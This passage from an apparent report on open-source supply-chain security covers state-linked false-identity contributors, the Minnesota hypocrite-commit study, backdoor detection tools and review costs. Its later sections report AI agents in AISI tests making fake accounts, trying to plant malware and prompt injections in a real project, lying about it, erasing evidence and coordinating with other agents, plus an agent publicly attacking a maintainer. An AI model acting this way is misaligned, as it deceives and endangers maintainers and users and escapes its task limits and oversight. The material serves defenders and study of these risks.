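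Records of this kind are still useful. Participants in the industry meeting that Lin and colleagues describe thought that a single commit rarely reveals intent and that a contributor's whole history is more informative. A maintainer can also use Nealon's first search without judging anybody's character. If people are merging their own changes without review, the project can require everyone to get a second approval.

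### North Korean developers under false names

The best-documented cases of people using false identities to join open projects on a state's behalf involve North Korea. Many of these people are after wages. CoinDesk (2024) spoke to more than a dozen cryptocurrency companies that had unknowingly hired North Korean developers, some of whom had impressive GitHub records. According to a United Nations report it cites, such workers earn the North Korean government as much as $600 million a year.

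The Ethereum Foundation's *ETH Rangers Program Recap* (2026) reports that investigators at the Ketman Project, funded by a stipend from the foundation, contacted about 53 projects and identified around 100 North Korean workers in six months. These were blockchain projects, which offer unusually direct access to money, so the figures may overstate how common the problem is in AI projects.

The cases reveal weaknesses in two of the admission rules. BeInCrypto's *Ethereum-Funded Project Exposes 100 North Korean IT Workers in Crypto* describes developers who posed as Japanese on a freelance site, using AI-generated photographs and forged identity papers. When investigators on a video call asked one of them to introduce himself in Japanese, he took off his headset and left. By then, projects had merged 62 pull requests linked to these developers across 11 repositories.

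A live conversation may be a better check than a scanned document, but it has limits. Heiner reports in *From North Korean IT Workers to IT Recruiters* that North Korean IT workers now recruit collaborators outside the country and take over real people's identities. A project could then receive a genuine passport from someone who won't be doing the work.

Electing people based on their past work has a similar weakness. The security company Group-IB found that North Korean workers follow a routine of inventing or acquiring a persona and then building a credible developer history for it. AI agents can build such a history much faster.

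A contributor with a false identity doesn't necessarily write bad code. In June 2025, Interchain Labs, which develops the Cosmos blockchain software, disclosed that a developer linked to North Korea had worked on two of its repositories. According to The Block's *Interchain Labs says former Cosmos maintainers unknowingly onboarded North Korea-linked actor* (2025), the person had worked for the project's previous maintainers from 2022 to 2024. Reviewers found no malicious code, and most of the person's work was no longer in use or planned. Interchain Labs had an interest in reassuring its users, but it also doubled its rewards for a month for finding vulnerabilities tied to the account. The developer later reapplied, and the company caught the application with its new checks.

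Keeper-Wallet, which stores cryptocurrency for users of the Waves blockchain, had received no legitimate changes since August 2023 when an account began updating it in May 2025. CryptoSlate's *North Korean dev hijacks dormant Waves repositories* reports that the updates included code to steal credentials, and that the account had the right to publish releases. Ketman linked the account to groups of North Korean contract workers. Removing unused rights and archiving dormant repositories would have given this developer much less opportunity to tamper with the project.

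### Attacks attributed to North Korea

North Korean groups have done much of their known damage to open-source software without first joining a project. In July 2026, Amazon's security researchers linked the attacks on chalk, debug and axios, and an earlier attack on a little-used package called typo-crypto, to one North Korean group. AWS's *Amazon identifies North Korean hacker group behind open-source supply chain attacks* gives this attribution medium confidence, based on shared code, techniques and control servers, and describes the motive as financial.

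AWS groups the attacks on chalk, debug and axios with the one on XZ Utils, as cases where attackers use a trusted position for a single attack. But Jia Tan became trusted by contributing to XZ Utils, whereas the other attackers took over the accounts of real maintainers.

AI software has been a target too. According to Windows Report's *Microsoft Links Mastra AI npm Supply Chain Attack*, Microsoft blamed the same group for compromising Mastra, a framework for building AI applications, in June 2026. Microsoft had found the same backdoor and control servers in the group's earlier operations.

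The Hacker News' *North Korea-Linked PolinRider Poisons Over 7,600 GitHub Repositories to Spread Malware* (2026) describes a campaign that also depends heavily on stolen access. The attackers hijack maintainers' accounts and steal GitHub tokens from infected computers, then use the tokens to alter repositories the victims can write to. They infect some of those computers by asking applicants in fake job interviews to run a test project.

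### Contributors with links to hostile states

Other contributors do not hide their links to a state that many governments distrust. In *Lying in wait* (2025), the intelligence company Strider looked for such people among the more than 100 contributors to openvino-genai, which helps people run generative AI models on ordinary computers. Strider gave over 21 per cent of them a risk score above zero, based on their connections to organisations it considers high-risk.

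Two maintainers received the highest score, four. Both had studied at a Russian university that does research for the defence ministry and had worked for companies that the US has sanctioned. Strider gives no dates for those jobs and no evidence that either person is still connected to the companies. In a second case study, Strider examined treelib, a Python package with about 878,000 downloads a month. Its owner works for the Chinese company Alibaba Cloud and has a doctorate from a university with military research ties.

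Strider presents no malicious code from any of the three, but it shows that they have considerable access. One of the openvino-genai maintainers also works on the automation that builds and publishes the software. A user could reasonably ask who checks those releases, but this question applies to anyone with the same access. Strider sells the screening tool it used, so it has a commercial reason to make the findings sound alarming.

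Some press coverage went beyond the evidence. Defense One's *Malicious states are working to weaponize open-source software* began by saying that hackers affiliated with China, Russia and North Korea were working to insert vulnerabilities into widely used software. It also noted that Strider hadn't specified how it traced people to their employers. Nickel (2025) wrote in *Git Grift*, a Politico newsletter, that hackers affiliated with foreign governments were contributing code. Strider's summary encourages this interpretation, because it describes known hacking groups and then moves on to people whose only listed risk is where they studied or worked.

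### The Linux removals

In October 2024, a US sanctions rule forced the Linux kernel, one of the largest open-source projects, to act on contributors' affiliations. On 18 October, Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior kernel developer, announced the removal of about a dozen people from the MAINTAINERS file, which lists who is responsible for each part of the code. The Record's *Linux creator approves de-listing of several kernel maintainers associated with Russia* puts the number at 11. The Insider's *I’m Finnish. Did you think I'd be supporting Russian aggression?* quotes the brief explanation, "various compliance requirements", and the offer to let them return if they provided sufficient documentation. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, cited the sanctions on Russia and said the project would not reverse the decision.

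Tux Machines' *Linus Torvalds affirms expulsion of Russian maintainers* (2024) summarises a fuller explanation from another kernel developer, James Bottomley, who described advice from the Linux Foundation's lawyers. The US Treasury keeps a list of Specially Designated Nationals, people and organisations that Americans generally may not do business with. Anyone who worked for a listed company, or had connections to one, could not stay in the file, and the project would have to restrict its collaboration with them. "Sufficient documentation" meant evidence that a person did not work for a listed organisation.

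The rule therefore depended on a maintainer's employer, and Russian citizenship alone was not a reason for removal. But the original announcement did not mention employers. Serge Semin, one of the removed maintainers, complained in a farewell message that its wording was vague and that his attempts to learn more had failed. Bottomley (2024) quoted the complaint in his reply, *Re: linux: Goodbye from a Linux community volunteer*. The project had restored one of the removed maintainers by early November, which suggests that it applied the rule too broadly at first.

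Other objections concerned the effect on the code. In *projects are left without maintainers*, a comment on the kernel news site LWN, alison (2024) pointed out that some drivers had lost their only maintainer. alison also noted how much of the kernel relies on Chinese developers, whom future sanctions might affect in the same way. Losing a driver's only maintainer can create a security risk, because nobody may be left to fix its flaws or notice a suspicious offer of help.

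The kernel developers cited legal compliance and did not accuse the removed maintainers of sabotage. A project run from the US, or with US sponsors, has to obey sanctions whether or not they make its code safer, and should get legal advice before removing anyone. A clear written explanation would also help the people affected correct mistakes. Not knowing that a contributor is covered by sanctions may not protect a project. According to CoinDesk, a company that pays a North Korean worker breaches sanctions even if it doesn't know where the worker is from.

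### Errors in nationality screening

Some organisations want to know much more about contributors than the law requires. Hamer and colleagues report that some organisations check the identity of every maintainer of the open-source software they use. Participants in the discussion they describe also mentioned the countries associated with maintainers as a possible risk factor. The known cases can help test whether that information would help.

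| Case | Evidence of a state link | Evidence of malicious code | Likely result of nationality screening |
|---|---|---|---|
| XZ Utils | None firm | Yes | Unknown, because nobody knows who Jia Tan was |
| Keeper-Wallet | Investigators' attribution to North Korea | Yes | Depends on seeing through a false identity |
| Cosmos | Investigators' attribution to North Korea | None found | Depends on seeing through a false identity |
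| axios | Attribution to a North Korean group | Yes | A miss, because a real maintainer owned the account |
| openvino-genai | Past employers and universities | None presented | Flags people with no known wrongdoing |

Screening people by nationality or past employers works best on those who are honest about their background, and attackers who expect it have an obvious reason to lie. The North Korean workers on the freelance site claimed to be Japanese, and someone who steals an account appears to have its owner's background.

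The screen also flags many honest people. If a project with 100 contributors used Strider's criteria and got the same result as openvino-genai, it would flag 21 of them. Even if one were a saboteur, the other 20 would be innocent, and the screen would not show who the saboteur was. The project might lose experienced reviewers and become less safe.

Affiliation can still matter slightly. A government that runs sensitive systems may reasonably worry that another state could pressure a maintainer who lives there, even one who has done nothing wrong. For most projects, though, requiring more than one maintainer to approve each release addresses this worry better than judging people by affiliation. It limits what a maintainer under pressure from any government can do, and it also helps when someone steals a maintainer's account.

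### Joining to gain AI capability

If an open AI project publishes its code, data and weights, anyone can download them without joining. Criminals and hostile states therefore have little need to join to improve their own AI, though people sometimes worry that they will. For example, a criminal who wants a better model for writing phishing emails can download the project's model without spending months fixing its bugs.

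The attackers in Strider's own examples often behave this way. Strider describes China-aligned groups that used SoftEther, an open-source program for private network connections, to keep access to victims' computers. Other groups searched GitHub for published attack code and leaked passwords. None of these groups had to become trusted contributors, so keeping them out of a project would not have stopped them from using its published work.

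Concern about who joins a project is more reasonable when members get something the public doesn't. A project may share unreleased weights with its members, discuss unfixed security flaws with them, or let them run jobs on donated machines. Contributors can also get personal help from experienced engineers, which may be more useful to a criminal group than the code. Projects can limit most of these benefits without closing themselves to contributors. For example, someone who reviews documentation doesn't need access to the training cluster, and someone who trains models doesn't need to see reports of unfixed vulnerabilities.

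## Reviewing code from outsiders

A reviewer can usually work out what a change does, but finding out why its author wrote it is much harder, because a deliberate flaw can look exactly like an honest mistake.

Wu and Lu's *On the Feasibility of Stealthily Introducing Vulnerabilities in Open-Source Software* describes a one-line patch that caused a security flaw in the Linux kernel. The kernel counts how many of its parts are using certain pieces of memory, and frees each piece when its count reaches zero. The patch lowered the count after an operation had failed, which is normally correct, but here another function then used the same memory and freed it a second time. The flaw lasted five years. The patch's author meant no harm, but a saboteur could have submitted the same line with the same explanation.

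The kernel developer Al Viro doubted that reviewers can spot malice in a patch. In a comment on *An update on the UMN affair*, Viro (2021) challenged another reader to show that malicious patches are easier to catch than innocent faulty ones. It is usually better for reviewers to judge the code rather than its author. A project should reject an unsafe change whatever the motive, and being unable to tell whether a change is safe is also reason enough to reject it.

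### The Minnesota experiment

Wu and Lu, of the University of Minnesota, tested the kernel's reviewers without telling them. They submitted "hypocrite commits", their term for small patches that fix a minor problem while introducing a serious one. In August 2020 they emailed the patches, each changing fewer than five lines, to maintainers under two false names, including James Bond. If a maintainer approved a patch, the researchers planned to reveal the flaw at once and supply a correct version, so that no flawed code would reach users.

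Their paper, which a leading security conference accepted for 2021, implies that maintainers approved three flawed patches and then agreed not to use them. The Linux Foundation's Technical Advisory Board, a group of senior kernel developers, gave a different account in *Report on University of Minnesota Breach-of-Trust Incident* (2021). The Board traced five patches sent under the false names.

| Patch | Was it faulty? | What the maintainers did |
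|---|---|---|
| A new error message | No, although the researchers meant it to be | Accepted it |
| A copy of an earlier bad patch | Yes | Rejected it within hours |
| A fix with a planted flaw | Yes | Pointed out the error within hours and suggested corrections |
| Another fix with a planted flaw | Yes | Found the error after six days and suggested corrections |
| A genuine fix, sent under a false name by accident | It was incomplete | Ignored it, because they knew by then that the name was false |

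The only patch that maintainers accepted was harmless because the researchers had misunderstood how the kernel handles that type of device. The Board concluded that its review processes had "worked as intended".

Three flawed patches are too few to support that conclusion. A review process that missed half of all such patches would still stop three in a row one time in eight. LWN, quoted in destinyland's *Linux Stops Reverting Most University of Minnesota Patches, Admits Good Faith*, reported that maintainers sometimes rejected the patches for reasons other than the planted flaws, so they may have stopped some without noticing the danger.

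Wu and Lu's figures for earlier patches are more informative. They looked at one type of memory error from January 2015 to August 2020 and compared the cases that maintainers had blocked with those that entered the kernel and were discovered later. Maintainers had caught about 57 per cent of the errors in the baseline group, but only 19 per cent of the kind that was hardest to catch. The true rates are probably lower, since some errors that entered the kernel are still undiscovered.

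An attacker can also try more than once. If reviewers have a 57 per cent chance of catching each flawed patch, an attacker who sends three has about an 82 per cent chance of getting at least one accepted. This calculation assumes that a failed attempt doesn't make reviewers more suspicious, but it often does, as when the maintainers stopped reading patches from a contributor using the name James Bond.

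### Objections, the ban and the audit

In December 2020, Lewis and colleagues complained to the conference's chairs, in *Ethics concerns about paper accepted for publication*, that the study had experimented on open-source developers. Wu and Lu argued that they were studying a process, not individuals, and the university's ethics board had agreed that the study wasn't human research. The maintainers disagreed. One reviewer had spent time teaching an apparent beginner to correct a patch that its author knew was bad, and the Board described reviewers' time as the community's scarcest resource.

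In the comments on LWN's *The TAB report on the UMN affair* (2021), one reader compared the UMN experiment to the fake phishing emails that companies send to test their staff. Another replied that someone senior has approved those tests and that employees have usually agreed to them as a condition of using the company's systems. A project could test its own reviewers in a similar way, by announcing that tests may happen and having a few leaders who know about each one and can stop a flawed patch before anyone merges it.

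The ban came months later, partly by mistake. On 6 April 2021, another developer at the university sent the kernel some poor patches based on the output of a new code-checking program. Kernel maintainer Greg Kroah-Hartman thought the experiment had resumed and told other maintainers to reject patches from the university's email addresses by default. According to *Intentionally buggy commits for fame—and papers* (Edge, 2021), he also prepared to undo 190 earlier patches and set aside 68 more for manual review.

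The April 2021 patches, which Kroah-Hartman had taken for sabotage, turned out to be honest work of poor quality. In 2020 a reviewer had made the opposite mistake, taking a deliberate flaw for a beginner's error. The ban would not have stopped the original experiment, because the researchers had sent those patches from Gmail accounts. One group's deception can also hurt other newcomers. Edge quotes a maintainer, Guenter Roeck, who had become "much less inclined to accept minor bug fixes from people I don't know".

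More than 80 developers helped check the university's earlier work, according to TechRadar's *More than 80 Linux devs called on to help to fix 'mess'*. The Board judged 349 of the 435 commits correct. It found 39 that were wrong and still needed fixing, and 25 that other developers had already corrected. Most of the remaining 22 no longer mattered or were older than the research group.

About 15 per cent of the commits had therefore been faulty when maintainers accepted them, although the university says its researchers submitted all their pre-experiment work in good faith. These honest mistakes are better evidence about kernel review than the three planted flaws, because there are many more of them and a saboteur could have submitted any of them on purpose. The rate for ordinary patches may be lower, since many of the university's patches dealt with obscure problems found by its research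 tools.

Wu and Lu withdrew their paper on 26 April 2021 and admitted in their letter to the conference (2021) that they should have involved the kernel community before starting. The University of Minnesota apologised for the extra work in its *Statement from Computer Science & Engineering confirming Linux Technical Advisory Board findings* (2021) and said that reviewers had stopped all four patches in the experiment. But the Board's records show that the one harmless patch entered the kernel's code, and Kroah-Hartman later asked for its removal because it had been submitted under a false name.

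The paper recommended that projects make contributors promise not to introduce bugs. The experiment gives reason to doubt that this would help. To submit their patches, the researchers agreed to a legal statement about the origin of the work, but they still used false identities.

### A crude attempt on an AI project

In November 2024, someone sent a pull request to EXO, an open project run by the AI startup EXO Labs. The pull request's title, "clarify mlx requirement for deepseek models", suggested a small correction, but the change added a long series of numbers to a Python file. BleepingComputer's *GitHub projects targeted with malicious commits to frame researcher* (2024) explains that the numbers stood for the characters of a short program that would download code from a website and run it. EXO didn't merge the change, and its co-founder Alex Cheema warned others about it.

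The website had no malicious file to download, so the attack would not have worked. Both the website and the GitHub account pointed to Mike Bell, a security researcher in Texas, who denied any involvement and said an impersonator was trying to smear him. Impersonation is plausible because anyone can open an account in another person's name, but nobody has established who was responsible. Investigators found at least 18 identical pull requests to other projects. Anyone can open a pull request without breaking into a project, although TechRadar's *GitHub projects are being targeted with malicious action* describes the culprit as breaking in.

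A reviewer could reject this change without guessing anything about the sender, as a maintainer did with the AI agent's code in the AI Security Institute's tests. The title didn't match the content, and the numbers had no obvious purpose. A Google engineer later recreated the change, and an AI review tool marked it as a critical security problem. A more careful attacker would avoid such a mismatch, so EXO's success is little evidence that its reviewers would catch a skilled one. The case is also a reason not to publicly accuse the person named on an account, since the attacker may want that person to be blamed.

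### Looking for backdoors by running the code

Kokkonis and colleagues built Lily, a tool that looks for backdoors by running a program instead of reading it. Lily uses fuzzing, which means feeding a program many automatically generated inputs. For each input, it records the types of request the program makes to the operating system, such as opening a file or starting another program. It raises an alarm only if the program's new version responds to an input with a combination of requests that doesn't occur in its normal tests, and the old version doesn't respond to that input in the same way.

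The researchers illustrate this with vsFTPd, a file-transfer program. In 2011 attackers replaced an official release with one that gave control of the server to anyone who logged in with a smiley face in their username. The new release differed from the old one by 1,407 lines in five files. Lily found an input that triggered the backdoor and pointed to seven lines in one file, which a person could check in minutes.

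A project can run Lily on each commit before merging it. A Linux distribution can run Lily on each release and compare the new package with the last one it shipped, which may reveal code that never appeared in the public repository. The researchers tested both uses on 13 backdoors, three from real attacks and ten that their group had created for an earlier benchmark. They ran each test 20 times.

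| | Commits | Releases |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless changes tested | 432 | 50 |
| Backdoored changes tested | 13 | 50 |
| Runs that caught the backdoor | 90% | 83% |
| Runs that raised a false alarm on a harmless change | 0.2% | 4.3% |

Each run took ten minutes on four processor cores. At that rate, testing the 64 changes that vLLM merges each day would occupy one four-core machine for just under 11 hours. This takes little computing, but somebody also has to write and maintain the code that connects the fuzzer to the program. Older releases had less mature versions of this code, and for three of the programs Lily detected the backdoor in only about 40 per cent of release runs.

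Lily can only detect behaviour that the fuzzer triggers. In a sample of 337 commits, the fuzzer reached an average of 32 per cent of the changed lines. The test set did not include XZ Utils, whose backdoor required a secret key that random inputs would almost never match. A maintainer who turns malicious could also switch the tool off, so the researchers suggest that the hosting platform run it outside the project's control.

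The test programs included web servers, image libraries and a database, but no software for training or serving AI models. Lily might do worse on such software. For instance, if someone altered a training program to quietly skip certain examples, it would probably still make the same types of request to the operating system.

### Screening changes with language models

Datadog, which sells monitoring and security software, uses language models to read almost 10,000 pull requests a week from its own staff and from outsiders. In *When an AI agent came knocking*, Hamsen, Serrania and Tafani-Dereeper describe a system called BewAIre that labels each change benign or malicious and gives its reasons. Security staff then examine the changes labeled malicious.

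On 27 February 2026, BewAIre flagged a malicious pull request 33 seconds after it arrived, but the build system had already run the attacker's command at 17 seconds. That attempt failed, but a second one 18 minutes later succeeded, and the attacker added a harmless commit to a side branch. Limits on what the automation could do protected the main code. Such screening can alert a person quickly, but a project also needs to control what its build system does before anyone responds.

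Datadog is reporting on its own tool, BewAIre, and the post shows only that the tool caught one fairly obvious attack. The post gives neither a detection rate nor a false-alarm rate, so another project can't tell how many attacks BewAIre would miss or how much work its alerts would create.

### How many alerts would be real

Because malicious changes are rare, even a low false-alarm rate can produce far more false alerts than real ones. Suppose that 1 change in 10,000 is malicious, and that a tool catches 90 per cent of malicious changes and wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless ones. Among 10,000 changes, it would correctly flag an average of 0.9 and wrongly flag about 100, so fewer than 1 alert in 100 would be real.

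The table compares this example with Lily's results on commits and with an earlier tool that looks for unusual behaviour by contributors. Kokkonis and colleagues report that the earlier tool caught 15 of 19 attacks but had a false-alarm rate of 10.75 per cent. The two tools had different test sets, so the comparison is rough. The last column assumes a person spends 15 minutes on each alert.

| Tool | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Alerts per 10,000 changes | Alerts that are real | Staff time |
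|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 90% | 1% | About 101 | 1 in 112 | 25 hours |
| Lily, on commits | 90% | 0.2% | About 21 | 1 in 23 | 5 hours |
| Earlier tool | 79% | 10.75% | About 1,076 | 1 in 1,360 | 269 hours |

Nobody knows the true share of malicious changes, and it surely varies between projects. If it were 1 in 100,000, only about 1 alert in 1,100 in the worked example would be real. Even at the original rate of 1 in 10,000, catching every malicious change would help little, because about 99 per cent of the alerts would still be false. A project choosing between tools with reasonably good detection should therefore compare their false-alarm rates first.

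Requiring two different signs of trouble can reduce false alarms. When Kokkonis and colleagues made Lily flag every unusual behaviour, 14 per cent of its runs on harmless commits raised an alarm, compared with 10 per cent when it flagged every new behaviour. Requiring both signs reduced the figure to 0.2 per cent.

Human reviewers should treat each alert as a reason to read the change again. An alert is far too weak as evidence to justify banning or accusing the contributor. A reviewer who has dismissed 100 false alarms may dismiss the real one out of habit, so it helps if the tool shows which lines caused the alert, as Lily does. Changes without an alert still need an ordinary review, because the tool in the example misses one malicious change in ten.

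### What stricter review costs

A project can also change its review rules. The figures below are for a project that merges 64 changes a day and spends 15 minutes reviewing each one, or 16 hours a day. The review time is an assumption that a project should replace with its own figure.

| Rule | Extra reviewer time each day | What it adds | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people review every change | 16 hours | Another chance to notice a flaw | Flaws that both people overlook |
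| The owner of the affected code must review it | Little, if the owner replaces another reviewer | Knowledge of the surrounding code | Anything the owner does, or a thief using the owner's account |
| Build scripts and unreadable files get an extra check | 1.6 hours, if 1 change in 20 needs another 30 minutes | Attention to places where code is easy to hide | Flaws in ordinary code |
| Contributors must keep changes small | Little, though there are more requests to handle | Changes that a reviewer can fully understand | Flaws that involve code outside the change |

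Two-person review takes the most work of these rules, and its benefit depends on how independently the two people work. If each reviewer misses 43 per cent of flaws, as Wu and Lu's baseline suggests, two independent reviewers would both miss about 19 per cent. But the second reviewer may skim a change because the first has approved it. This should be less likely if one is asked to check that the change works and the other to consider how someone could abuse it.

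Code ownership would help most with flaws like the one that lasted five years in the kernel, which a reviewer could spot only by knowing what another function did. It adds little burden when an owner is available. But if one person owns a busy part of the code, changes will pile up, and the owner may start approving them too quickly. Ideally, each important part of a project should have at least two owners.

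Extra checks on build scripts and unreadable files are probably the best place for a small project to start. XZ's attacker hid code in test files. To make this harder, a project can ask contributors to supply a readable script that generates each test file, and have a maintainer run the script and compare the results. A few files, such as a damaged sample from a real bug report, can't be recreated this way, so the project can keep them in a separate folder that the build process can't open.

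Small changes are easier to understand, and the kernel's rules for its stable versions limit patches to 100 lines and one fix each. But size is a poor guide to safety, since Wu and Lu found 138 recorded kernel vulnerabilities that came from patches of fewer than 30 lines. An attacker can also spread a change over several steps. For example, the intruders who broke into PHP's code server added a backdoor, removed it and then restored it. When a contributor sends a series of related patches, the reviewer should also check their combined effect before approving the last one.

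## AI agents as contributors

Careful code review takes a person's time, and AI agents now let contributors use up that time with very little effort. An AI agent is a program in which a language model plans and carries out a series of actions by itself. It can write a pull request in minutes and send another as soon as a maintainer rejects the first. If each review takes 15 minutes, 20 unwanted pull requests a day would take up five hours of maintainers' time.

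*An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (The Shamblog, 2026), by a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, reports a surge of poor contributions from people using coding agents. Matplotlib is a Python library for drawing charts, with about 130 million downloads a month. At first these people pasted in what the AI had written, but by early 2026 some agents were contributing without human involvement.

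Most contributions made with AI agents are probably not malicious, but they make a project easier to attack. Reviewers tired from handling them miss more problems. Attackers, who already benefit from being able to try repeatedly, can now do so with very little work. Maintainers can also no longer treat effort as a sign of commitment, because a newcomer who fixes a tedious bug may have typed one sentence to an agent instead of spending an evening on it.

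### The AI Security Institute incident

An AI agent attacked a public open-source project during AISI tests on two cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks where an agent has to find a protected piece of data. AISI's incident report covers 122 runs of seven models in July 2026. In 10 of these runs, agents took a total of 19 actions on the live internet that went beyond the task. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. Most of the 19 came from one long effort by a single Mythos 5 agent, so they were not 19 separate attacks.

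That agent had failed to solve the exercise by permitted means. *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the agent noticed a machine in the test network contacting GitHub, and searched there for software the machine might be downloading. It chose an unrelated open-source project and planned to get malicious code into it, then wait for an update to carry the code back to the test network. The plan could not have worked because the test network didn't use the software.

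The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) reports that an AI agent researched an open-source project's maintainers and sent a pull request that combined a working bug fix with hidden malware. The agent kept trying for 34 hours. It used a second false identity, posing as a user of the software, to say that the code had been checked and was fine. It also emailed developers under invented names and tried to plant instructions that their AI coding assistants might follow.

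AISI's summary credits a human maintainer with catching the malicious code. But The Record's *Anthropic AI agent faked identities, phished real developers* says another GitHub user publicly identified it, and iTnews' *How a Texas student blew the whistle* describes that user as a student who learned only later that they had been dealing with an AI agent. AISI also mentions a member of the public, perhaps the same student, who opened the suspicious code in an isolated environment. When challenged, the agent called the malware an accident, rewrote its change history to remove the evidence and posted more false endorsements. The maintainer closed the pull request.

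AISI discovered the activity separately on 28 July, when its security monitoring detected data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. Staff stopped all the runs within an hour, but the unsanctioned activity had begun on 25 July. The monitoring covered AISI's systems in general and was not designed to watch the agents as they worked.

Some agents also helped one another. One left public messages on GitHub telling other agents on the same exercise how to reuse its accounts, and later agents found and used them. A maintainer who sees several accounts agreeing may therefore be dealing with more than one agent, even if nobody has organised them.

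### Test conditions and their limits

AISI had given the models open internet access and switched off the misuse filters to measure the models' maximum capabilities. The public can't use them in this configuration. The agents already had permission to go online, so they did not break out of their test environment.

In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the intended solution appear off limits, leaving the agent no obvious way to finish the task within the rules. AISI thinks near-impossible tasks may make models more likely to break rules, but some agents also misbehaved when their instructions were correct. AISI also had not told the agents to avoid deceiving people, because it had not thought this necessary for models trained to behave well.

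Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs, or 21 per cent, and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of 35, or 3 per cent. The two rates can't be fairly compared, because AISI has not shown that it tested the models under the same conditions. They also do not measure how many pull requests from ordinary coding agents are attacks. AISI says it does not know how likely such behaviour is in other settings, and that it has found no resulting real-world harm.

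In August, AISI was also unsure when the agent had recognised that its targets were real, or whether it had thought they were part of the exercise.

### Why the model attacked

In October, AISI published *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), a study of why the model had acted this way. The study concludes that Mythos 5 probably engaged in "motivated reasoning", meaning that it reached whatever conclusion allowed it to continue with the task instead of weighing the evidence fairly.

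Mythos 5 often concluded that the project's maintainer was also an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant. But many human programmers use such assistants, so the file doesn't show whether the maintainer is human. The researchers compiled 15 types of clearly invalid argument like this one. Whenever the models made such an argument, it supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Mythos 5 also made these arguments more often than less capable Anthropic models did, so a simple lack of ability is an unlikely explanation.

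The researchers then tested whether better information would stop the attack. During a long task, an agent regularly summarizes its progress and continues from the summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the malicious pull request, added facts showing that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test, and let Mythos 5 continue in a simulation. With 16 such additions, it still attacked every time. When they also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in three of 25 attempts.

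Mythos 5 gave quite different answers when the researchers only asked it about the situation. After about four additions, it usually said that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the task. Five of the other six models also attacked in situations where, when asked, they said an attack would cause harm. The study suggests that safety training may carry over better to answering questions than to long, difficult tasks, but AISI doesn't have the training details needed to confirm this.

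These results come from AISI's simulations, so Constantin's statement that Mythos 5 kept attacking after learning that its targets were real describes simulated targets, not a real maintainer. The results still suggest that a maintainer should not rely on persuasion. Telling an agent that its target is a real person may not change what it does, and a long argument takes up more of the maintainer's time. It is safer to close the pull request, block the account and report it.

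The researchers also created 100 simulated security exercises to see how often other models would attack an unrelated project.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for stopping in other runs |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Outside the task, or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Outside the task, or harmful |
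| Opus 5 | 1% | Outside the task, or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Outside the task, or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Outside the task, or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The reasons come from the models' written reasoning, which may not be accurate. If the reasons are right, GPT-5.5's score of zero is less reassuring than Opus 5.5's, because GPT-5.5 might have attacked if attacking had been easier.

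Newer Anthropic models did much better than Mythos 5, but they were also more likely to recognise the exercise as a test of their behaviour, so the researchers can't tell how much of the improvement is real. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra attacked more often than earlier OpenAI models. However, the model stated in 89 per cent of its runs that the results it was seeing were fabricated, so it might act differently on the real internet.

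### Comparison with XZ Utils

The Mythos 5 agent used much the same social pressure as the people behind the XZ Utils backdoor, but the XZ operation took about 620 times as long. In both cases, false identities posing as ordinary users pressed a maintainer to accept what the attacker wanted, and useful code helped disguise the attack. When someone noticed a problem, both attackers tried to explain away the evidence.

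| | XZ Utils | Mythos 5 agent |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent | Two years and five months | 34 hours |
| Useful work beforehand | Many sound patches over two years | One bug fix, sent with the malware |
| What the false users wanted | Faster merging and a new maintainer | Approval of one pull request |
| Rights obtained | Merging and publishing | None |
| How far the code got | Official releases and some Linux distributions | Rejected before merging |

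The agent's haste probably helped the project by making the contribution look suspicious. Within two days, the project received code from a stranger, an endorsement from another stranger and pressure to approve the code. These match several warning signs that the Open Source Security Foundation published after XZ. Jia Tan gave Lasse Collin no such reason for suspicion in the first months.

Agents could also spend years earning a project's trust. Jia Tan's two years of useful work took the labor of one or more people. Somebody who wanted to repeat the operation could have agents do this work at many projects at once, then attack only the ones that granted publishing rights. No agent is known to have completed such an attack. The AISI agent was trying to finish an exercise, and a trusted position two years later would not have helped it do so. A patient attack would therefore more likely come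 from a person directing agents than from an agent acting on its own.

### Reputation, abuse and disruption

In February 2026, an AI agent using the name Kai Gritun showed how quickly an account can build a record of accepted work. According to the security company Socket, it opened about 100 pull requests within two weeks of joining GitHub, and more than 20 projects merged some of its code. The changes were small, and none is known to have contained malicious code.

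Each of those projects may have made a reasonable decision, since a correct fix is useful whoever wrote it. The risk comes later, if another project treats the list of merged changes as evidence that a trustworthy person is behind the account. Twenty small fixes in 20 projects show that the account can produce acceptable code, but they are much weaker evidence of trustworthiness than 20 fixes in one project, where the same maintainers would have had a chance to get to know the contributor.

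An agent can also pressure an individual maintainer. After the maintainer who writes The Shamblog closed a pull request from an agent called MJ Rathbun, the agent published a blog post attacking the maintainer's character. The maintainer interprets the post as an attempt to shame them into accepting the code. The agent's operator was unknown at first but later came forward. Outsiders can rarely tell how much of an agent's conduct its operator asked for, so a project should be cautious about calling such behaviour autonomous.

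An AI agent has also disrupted Fedora's bug tracker. Bug trackers matter for security because attacks sometimes first appear as ordinary faults, as the XZ backdoor did on Fedora. If agents fill a tracker with mistaken reports or changes, volunteers might overlook a report that points to an attack.

It helps to separate what these incidents did from what people fear could follow.

| Incident | Demonstrated | Feared |
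|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 agent | Deception of real people and a failed attempt to plant malware | Infected developers and users, if the project had merged the code |
| Kai Gritun | Many accepted changes in two weeks | Later misuse of the trust this earned |
| MJ Rathbun | A published attack on a named volunteer | Maintainers accepting bad code to avoid abuse |
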